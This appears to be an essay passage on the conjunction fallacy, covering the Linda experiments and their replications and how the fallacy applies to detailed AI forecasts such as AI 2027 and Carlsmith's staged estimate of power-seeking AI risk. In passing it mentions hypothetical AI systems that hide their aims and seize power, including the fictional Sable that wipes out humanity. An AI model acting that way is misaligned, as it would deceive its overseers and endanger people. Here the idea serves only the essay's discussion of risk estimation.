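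Hertwig also suggested that the 1996 result might have arisen because "bank tellers and active feminists" can mean everyone in either group, just as "We invited friends and colleagues" includes people who were only one of the two. In an unpublished 1997 study, people estimated on average that 337 of 1,000 women like Linda fitted this phrase, compared with 132 for bank tellers and 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". Nearly a third of those who saw the "and" version asked the experimenter which meaning he intended.

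### The joint experiments

Hertwig and Kahneman then agreed to test the question together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They published the results in *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects*. Hertwig proposed the phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", which is clumsy but hard to read as "either". He predicted it would remove the effect, while Kahneman predicted it would not. Each participant judged only one of the key groups.

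In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021), Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with 1,032 people recruited online. They had registered their predictions in advance. The table gives the average estimates of how many of 100 women like Linda belong to each group.

| Experiment | "bank tellers" | "bank tellers and feminists" | "bank tellers and are feminists" |
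|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, one filler item | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2001, no filler items | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 2001, five filler items | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| 2021, no filler items | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

Kahneman's prediction came true in the experiment with one filler item, which asked about high school teachers. Hertwig then proposed removing that item, and without it his own prediction came true. Kahneman asked for a third experiment with several filler items, and the conjunction effect returned for both phrases.

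Hertwig and Kahneman interpreted this result differently. Hertwig noted that the filler items had lowered the estimate for bank tellers but left the "and are" estimate much the same, so an experimenter could make the effect appear or vanish by choosing what else to ask. The third experiment also used students from a different university, who ranked the groups before giving numbers. Kahneman thought that people who saw a single question had examined its wording more carefully. Hertwig conceded that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the effect, and Kahneman conceded that people sometimes override representativeness.

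The 2021 experiment had no filler items and about 250 people in each group, compared with about 96 in the 2001 experiment without filler items. For Linda, the average for both conjunctions was about twice the average for bank tellers, and it made no difference whether the phrase contained "are". This is evidence against Hertwig's explanation of the Linda result. It also weakens the case for Kahneman's idea that people read a question more carefully when it stands alone, because that idea was meant to explain a difference that did not reappear.

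Both teams also used a second character, James, the son of bohemian artists, who dropped out of college and travelled to Asia to learn crafts. In 2001, without filler items, people estimated on average that 19.8 of 100 men like him were Republicans and 42.7 were "Republicans and artists", but only 20.0 when the phrase was "Republicans and are artists". Since the estimate for artists alone was 45.1, many people had probably read the first phrase as "Republicans or artists". In 2021 the average estimates showed no conjunction error for James, with 18.4 for Republicans and 15.2 and 15.6 for the two conjunctions. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that James is less obviously an artist than Linda is a feminist. That seems right, as people estimated that 36 of 100 men like James were artists and 58 of 100 women like Linda were feminists.

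The same participants also estimated the share of bank tellers in the whole American population. Each person answered all three questions, yet their average estimates were 21.5% of women, 9.9% of men and 8.6% of people. This is impossible, because the share for all people must lie between the shares for women and men. Estimates this careless are a reason not to take the exact size of any of these gaps very seriously.

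### Payment and discussion

Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, asked 361 Californian students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller, with no other options. Some worked alone, while others could discuss the question in pairs or trios before each person answered. Some got $2 for taking part, and others got $4 only if they answered correctly.

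| | Errors with a flat fee | Errors when only a correct answer paid |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 58% | 33% |
| Pairs | 48% | 13% |
| Trios | 26% | 10% |

Charness and colleagues conclude that the fallacy is of little concern for economics. But they also told the students in the $4 groups that there was a correct answer, which suggests a logic puzzle and discourages reading "probable" as, say, "plausible". The lower error rates could come from more effort or from a clearer question. *The Conjunction Effect* reports a substantial number of errors even when people received payment and feedback for correct answers.

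Discussion helped less than it would have if anyone who saw the right answer had always convinced the others. In that case, the error rate in trios with a flat fee would have been about 0.58³, or 20%. In 3 of the 29 trios, one student answered correctly and the other two did not. Deleting the word "single" from the description also reduced errors, from 58% to 36% among people working alone for a flat fee.

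### What causes the error?

Gigerenzer also complained that representativeness is too vague to explain anything, because it doesn't specify how people judge fit or when they will rely on it. He compared it to the explanation given by a doctor in Molière that opium makes people sleep because of its sleep-inducing properties. The complaint was fair in 1996, and researchers have since proposed more exact accounts.

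Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2008), in *Probability, confirmation, and the conjunction fallacy*, argue that people report how strongly the evidence supports a claim instead of how probable the claim is. Evidence supports a claim if it makes the claim more probable than it was before. Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 women are bank tellers and 100 of those are feminists. Linda's description fits 1,000 of the women, including 10 tellers, of whom 4 are feminists. Learning the description then lowers the probability of teller from 2% to 1% and raises that of feminist teller from 0.1% to 0.4%. The description supports feminist teller and counts against teller, although teller is still more probable. One common measure of support, for a claim h and a description D, is

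log [P(D | h) / P(D | not h)]

In the example, the description is about four times as common among feminist tellers as among all other women, so the measure is positive for "feminist teller". The description is about half as common among tellers as among non-tellers, so the measure is negative for "teller".

Fintan Costello proposed a competing explanation in 2009. He suggested that people follow the rules of probability but make random errors in their estimates, so they sometimes rate a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts. In the simplest version, where the errors in both estimates are equally large, this should happen at most half the time, and reach half only when the two probabilities are equal. That version can't explain an error rate of 85%, but Costello and Paul Watts argued in 2017 that another version can explain high rates.

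Tentori and colleagues compared these explanations in a 2013 experiment, which she describes in *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*. They told people that O. has a degree in violin performance, and asked whether O. was most likely to be an expert mountaineer, a mountaineer who gives music lessons, or a mountaineer who owns an umbrella. Most people thought O. more likely to own an umbrella than to give music lessons. Random errors should therefore favour the umbrella, since the probability of "mountaineer with an umbrella" is closer to that of "mountaineer". But 83% of those who made the error chose the music lessons.

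This is good evidence against random error as the main cause, and against the idea that people average the two probabilities. It doesn't count against Tversky and Kahneman, because giving music lessons also fits a violinist better than owning an umbrella does. Tentori describes the support account as a more precise and general version of representativeness.

### Is it nailed down?

The conjunction fallacy is as well established as almost anything in this field. It appears in the Linda problem whether people see both statements or only one, and in other problems it persists despite bets and careful wording. It did not appear in the James problem, so combining an unlikely claim with a likelier one does not always produce it.

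Yudkowsky wrote that the conventional interpretation is almost completely nailed down. The evidence supports him if he meant only that many people make a real mistake, and later work has strengthened that case. But some of the usual answers come from misreadings. Hertwig and Gigerenzer estimate that 20% to 50% of people adopt the exclusive reading. In one study they cite, 52% of 61 people broke the conjunction rule, but only 26% both broke it and read "teller" as the experimenters intended. If Yudkowsky meant that representativeness, as Tversky and Kahneman described it, is the established cause, he claimed too much. The support account, which was still new in 2007, explains the same answers.

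How often people make the mistake depends on how the question is asked. In Hertwig and Gigerenzer's experiments, 21 of 24 students broke the conjunction rule when asked to rank probabilities, but none of 20 did when asked to count.

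## What does the finding warn about detailed AI scenarios?

Some of the experiments in the 1983 paper come much closer to forecasting than the Linda problem does. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 Canadian undergraduates about events that might happen in 1983. One of the questions was the flood problem that Yudkowsky quoted to Loosemore. The average estimate was 2.2% for a North American flood that would drown more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% in the group that judged a Californian earthquake causing such a flood. (All the averages for these forecasts are geometric means, which a few very high answers distort less.)

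Three months later they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts (*Conjunction Fallacy* says all of them were), and many had used scenarios in their work. One group gave a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union an average probability of 0.14%. Another group, asked about the same break together with a Russian invasion of Poland, gave 0.47%. The average estimate for a 30% fall in American oil consumption was 0.22% by itself and 0.36% together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

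### Why a cause makes an outcome easier to believe

Feminism makes the bank teller more like Linda. The invasion of Poland does something else, because it gives the two governments a reason to break off relations. Tversky and Kahneman think people find it more natural to judge how likely a break would be if the invasion happened, and that this higher figure pulls their answer upwards. Suppose an invasion has a 2% chance, and a break has a 20% chance if there is one. Then

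P(invasion and break) = P(invasion) × P(break | invasion) = 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004

The correct answer is 0.4%, but the story makes people think of the 20%.

Tversky and Kahneman tested whether a causal link contributes to the error by asking 115 students about Mr F., a man supposedly picked at random from a health survey. Of these students, 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. A new group was asked about Mr F. having had a heart attack and an unrelated Mr G. being over 55, and only 29% made the equivalent mistake. Each fact was as likely as before, so much of the error must have come from the link between age and heart attacks.

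A motive can have the same effect. Students read about a businessman with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation again. Asked about the possibility that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict, but 50% did so when the description added the motive "to prevent him from talking to the police". Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive or cause tends to raise estimates when it explains the event, seems fairly likely in itself and doesn't come to mind unprompted.

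These comparisons between groups show that some estimate is wrong, but not which one. Nick Tarleton, commenting on Yudkowsky's follow-up post "Burdensome Details", pointed out that naming a cause can give people real information. Forecasters who had overlooked Poland might sensibly raise their estimate of a break once someone mentioned it. Another commenter, Hastings, gave the example of a 180-digit number. It is hard to tell whether such a number has a factor beginning with 2, but a computer can check a proposed factor in seconds.

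Tarleton's explanation seems less likely for professional forecasters in July 1982, when Poland had already been under martial law for seven months. But it matters when applying the finding to stories about the future, because a reader who finds an outcome more probable after reading a story may have been misled by it, or may have underestimated the probability before.

### The cost of a detail

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Burdensome Details*, tried to draw a practical habit from the experiments. The forecasters in Istanbul never saw the two versions side by side, so knowing the conjunction rule would not have been enough. They also needed to be wary every time they saw the word "and".

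His main example is an experiment from 1981, in which 68% of people thought President Reagan more likely to support unwed mothers and cut funding to local governments than to support unwed mothers. Yudkowsky thinks people average the plausible claim with the implausible one, when they should be adding up the improbabilities. He measures improbability in bits, where

bits = −log₂ P

One bit is a chance of 1 in 2, and each further bit halves the chance. If the funding cut is 1 bit and support for unwed mothers is 4 bits (1 in 16), the two together are 5 bits (1 in 32).

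Adding the improbabilities of two events gives the right total only if the second is calculated assuming that the first has happened. One commenter suggested that Reagan might have supported unwed mothers as part of a deal to reduce spending. If he would have done it only in such a deal, then support together with spending cuts is exactly as likely as support alone, at 1 in 16. So adding a detail doesn't make a scenario less likely if the outcome already requires that detail.

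### From futurists to AI

*Conjunction Fallacy* never mentions AI, but Yudkowsky had already applied the fallacy to AI predictions in his 2006 message about Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* predicts that AI will come from reverse-engineering the human brain and that people will gradually merge with it. Yudkowsky replied that "someone will create AI" must be more probable than "someone will create AI by reverse-engineering the human brain". He thought the book had far too many details to be true.

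He also conceded that, to make this criticism, he ought to pick a detail and show that it was wrong, because otherwise "you might as well say the same about a detailed physics textbook". A physics textbook makes thousands of claims, and they are unlikely to all be correct, but nobody rejects its account of gravity for that reason. Additional details make a conclusion less likely only when the conclusion depends on them.

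Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, extended the warning to decisions about catastrophes. He cites a study of business students about to travel to Bangkok. On average, one group would pay $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, a second $13.90 for both flights, and a third $7.44 for the whole trip. He feared that governments would likewise spend too much on vivid, specific threats and too little on defences that work against many of them.

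The chapter also applies the warning to reassuring stories. If humanity's safety depends on A, B, C, D and E all holding, the failure of any one could be fatal. Yudkowsky notes that people overestimate the chance that seven events will all happen when each has a 90% chance. If the events are independent, that chance is 48%. So with seven independent safeguards that are each 90% reliable, there is a 52% chance that at least one fails.

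The following year he presented the fallacy at the Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI in New York. A reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) called it a ridiculous example, arguing that "plausible" doesn't mean "probable". Hertwig and Gigerenzer had made a more careful version of that objection, but it hardly applies to the forecasting experiments, in which people chose percentages.

### The dispute over AI 2027

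In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent within a few years. In the summary, they call it their "best guess" about what the impact of superhuman AI might look like.

In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, the programmer Taylor Lunt (2025) objected that the forecast rests on a long chain of reasoning in which every step adds uncertainty. He admitted that he had not read all 193 pages of supporting material, and said that needing so many made him suspicious. He also thought a specific scenario was more likely to be wrong than a general forecast, which restates the conjunction rule. A comment under his post links to *Conjunction Fallacy*.

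But 193 pages might contain many claims that all have to be true, or a lot of evidence for a few. The step that Lunt examines most closely is a list of alternatives. The forecasters estimated how long it would take, if people did the work, to get from an AI that matches the best human coders to one that matches the best AI researchers. They gave a 15% chance to almost no time, 25% to two years, and 30% to each of two obstacles that would take five years. These chances add up to 100%, so listing the alternatives doesn't make the forecast less probable. Lunt's better point is that the percentages are guesses. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, agreed in the comments that there was "a ton of guesswork", though he still considered the forecasts among the best available.

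The conjunction rule applies more directly to the scenario's dates. Suppose a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening as described if the earlier ones did. The whole story then has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of coming true. Suppose also that a step that goes wrong only delays events by a year. The version with no delays is still the most likely single path, because any particular path with one delay has a less than 3% chance. But the chance of at least one delay is 89%, and the median delay is two years.

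*Thoughts on AI 2027*, from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, describes much the same problem under the heading "Mode ≠ Median". It explains that the AI 2027 team chose the most plausible next step each time, which tends to produce plans with no allowance for delay. It adds that nobody involved seemed to expect events to move as fast as the story. Lifland told Lunt that the scenario had been faster than about 80% of the futures he considered possible. Kokotajlo said that his median had been 2028 when the scenario came out and was now 2029. Lunt was right that a reader could easily miss these slower forecasts, since the title includes the year 2027.

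The detail does have a use. Lunt opens his post with Alexander's explanation that the *AI 2027* team wanted to write something concrete enough for people to disagree with and then write their own version. Lunt did that, making about twenty predictions for the end of 2027. They are unlikely all to come true, but it would be unfair to dismiss his view for that reason, just as it is unfair to dismiss *AI 2027* for it.

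### Many routes to one outcome

An improbable story can illustrate a probable outcome. If there are five independent routes to an outcome, each with a 10% chance, the chance that at least one of them leads there is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

A novelist who describes one route to an outcome may well be right about the outcome even though the route is probably wrong. A commenter called Richard3 defended futurists this way under *Burdensome Details*. He wrote that most detailed scenarios are meant to say that "something like this will happen", and that many people need an example to understand an abstract danger. He added that some readers will mistake the invented details for the actual claim.

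In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI tell a long story in which an AI called Sable wipes out humanity. They present it as only one way things could go. They think the ending is much easier to predict than the route, just as one can predict that a chess program will beat an amateur without knowing its moves. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's 2007 warning. But the story can't show that many other routes lead to the same ending, so the book's other arguments have to do that.

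The figure of 41% also depends on the routes being independent. If all five require an AI that wants to seize power and can hide that aim, they all fail when no such AI exists. In the extreme case where the routes always succeed or fail together, the chance of the outcome is 10%. It is 50% if no two routes can both happen.

Long lists of routes to an outcome can mislead in another way, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains. If twenty independent routes each have a 5% chance, the outcome is 64% likely. If the true figure for each is 1%, the total is only 18%. Few readers would object to 5% for any single route, but twenty such small overestimates produce a large error in the total.

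### Multiplying too many stages

People who have learned to distrust long stories can make the opposite mistake and judge them too unlikely. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies out to 1.6% (0.5⁶). By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

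In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky describes an error he had previously called the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy". (Loosemore had used that name in 2006 for a different complaint.) The error is to divide an event into stages, give each a middling probability and multiply them into a very small number. Yudkowsky thinks people do this because they forget to assume that the earlier stages happened when they estimate the later ones, overlook ways of skipping a stage, and hesitate to give any stage a probability as high as 90%. If ten stages each have a 95% chance, given that the earlier ones happened, the outcome has about a 60% chance, but someone who cautiously estimates 80% for each stage gets about 11%.

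An invented example shows how much the first of these mistakes can matter. Suppose there is an even chance that a candidate is strong, with a 90% chance of passing any stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. Before the race, the chance of passing any particular stage is 50%, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But the real chance of passing all six is

0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%

A candidate who has passed four stages is almost certainly strong and has about an 81% chance of passing the last two.

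Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of the post, calls the fallacy "purported". It also warns that multiple-stage arguments may be more persuasive to readers who know about the conjunction fallacy, because they have learned that long conjunctions are improbable and may not check whether the numbers for each stage are reasonable.

Yudkowsky went too far when he advised people never to reason this way. The rule for multiplying stages is valid as long as each probability assumes the earlier stages:

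P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

One comment under his post quotes a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that the top forecasters used such breakdowns all the time. Other commenters objected that the name makes it too easy to dismiss an estimate just for having stages, without finding a mistake in it. They thought Yudkowsky had done this to Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chances that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them) would work, which he had called a ridiculous example. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, accepted that the post described a way to get a prediction badly wrong. He had already revised his estimate to remove steps that were very likely to succeed.

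The best-known dispute over staged estimates of AI risk concerns a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He gave probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95% to six stages, each assuming the earlier ones had occurred, and multiplied them to get about 5%. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report, notes that he later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

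Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, called the report well-reasoned but the 5% "much too low". He thought it more natural to see catastrophe as something that could happen in many ways. Lifland made a related criticism in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, arguing that the choice of stages may have pushed everyone's estimates down. Carlsmith asks what has to go wrong for catastrophe to happen, but one could instead ask what has to go right for humanity to reach lasting safety. Multiplying six stages at 60% each gives a 5% chance of catastrophe under Carlsmith's framing and a 5% chance of safety under the alternative.

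In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a discussion of the report, Carlsmith agreed that the multiple-stage fallacy was a legitimate worry. He added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer stages and asks for the probability that each one is false. But he refused to give up stages, because a single estimate can hide how many things have to be true, and that seems right. Lifland's point shows that the stages need checking from both directions, but neither he nor Soares can show that 5% is too low just by counting stages. They have to say which probability is wrong, or which route to catastrophe the stages leave out.

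### Reading a scenario

Distrust of detailed stories is not a reason to expect slow progress. Lunt's prediction that language models would level off was also a detail, and it needed as much evidence as the claim that they would speed up.

A reader of an AI scenario should therefore first ask what the author would still believe if the story's details turned out to be wrong. For *AI 2027*, that belief might be that AI could automate its own research within several years, whichever company gets there first. The reader should then ask how anyone could know each detail that this claim depends on. The other details are illustration, and the story is no less useful if they turn out to be wrong.

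It also helps to write down a probability for the outcome before reading the story, and another afterwards. If the second is higher, the reader should be able to name the reason, such as a route to the outcome they hadn't considered. If the only reason is that the story felt real, they should go back to the first number. When the author multiplies the probabilities of successive stages, the reader can imagine that the first few have already happened and then estimate the next one again. When the author lists many routes to the outcome, the reader can look for one event that would block them all.
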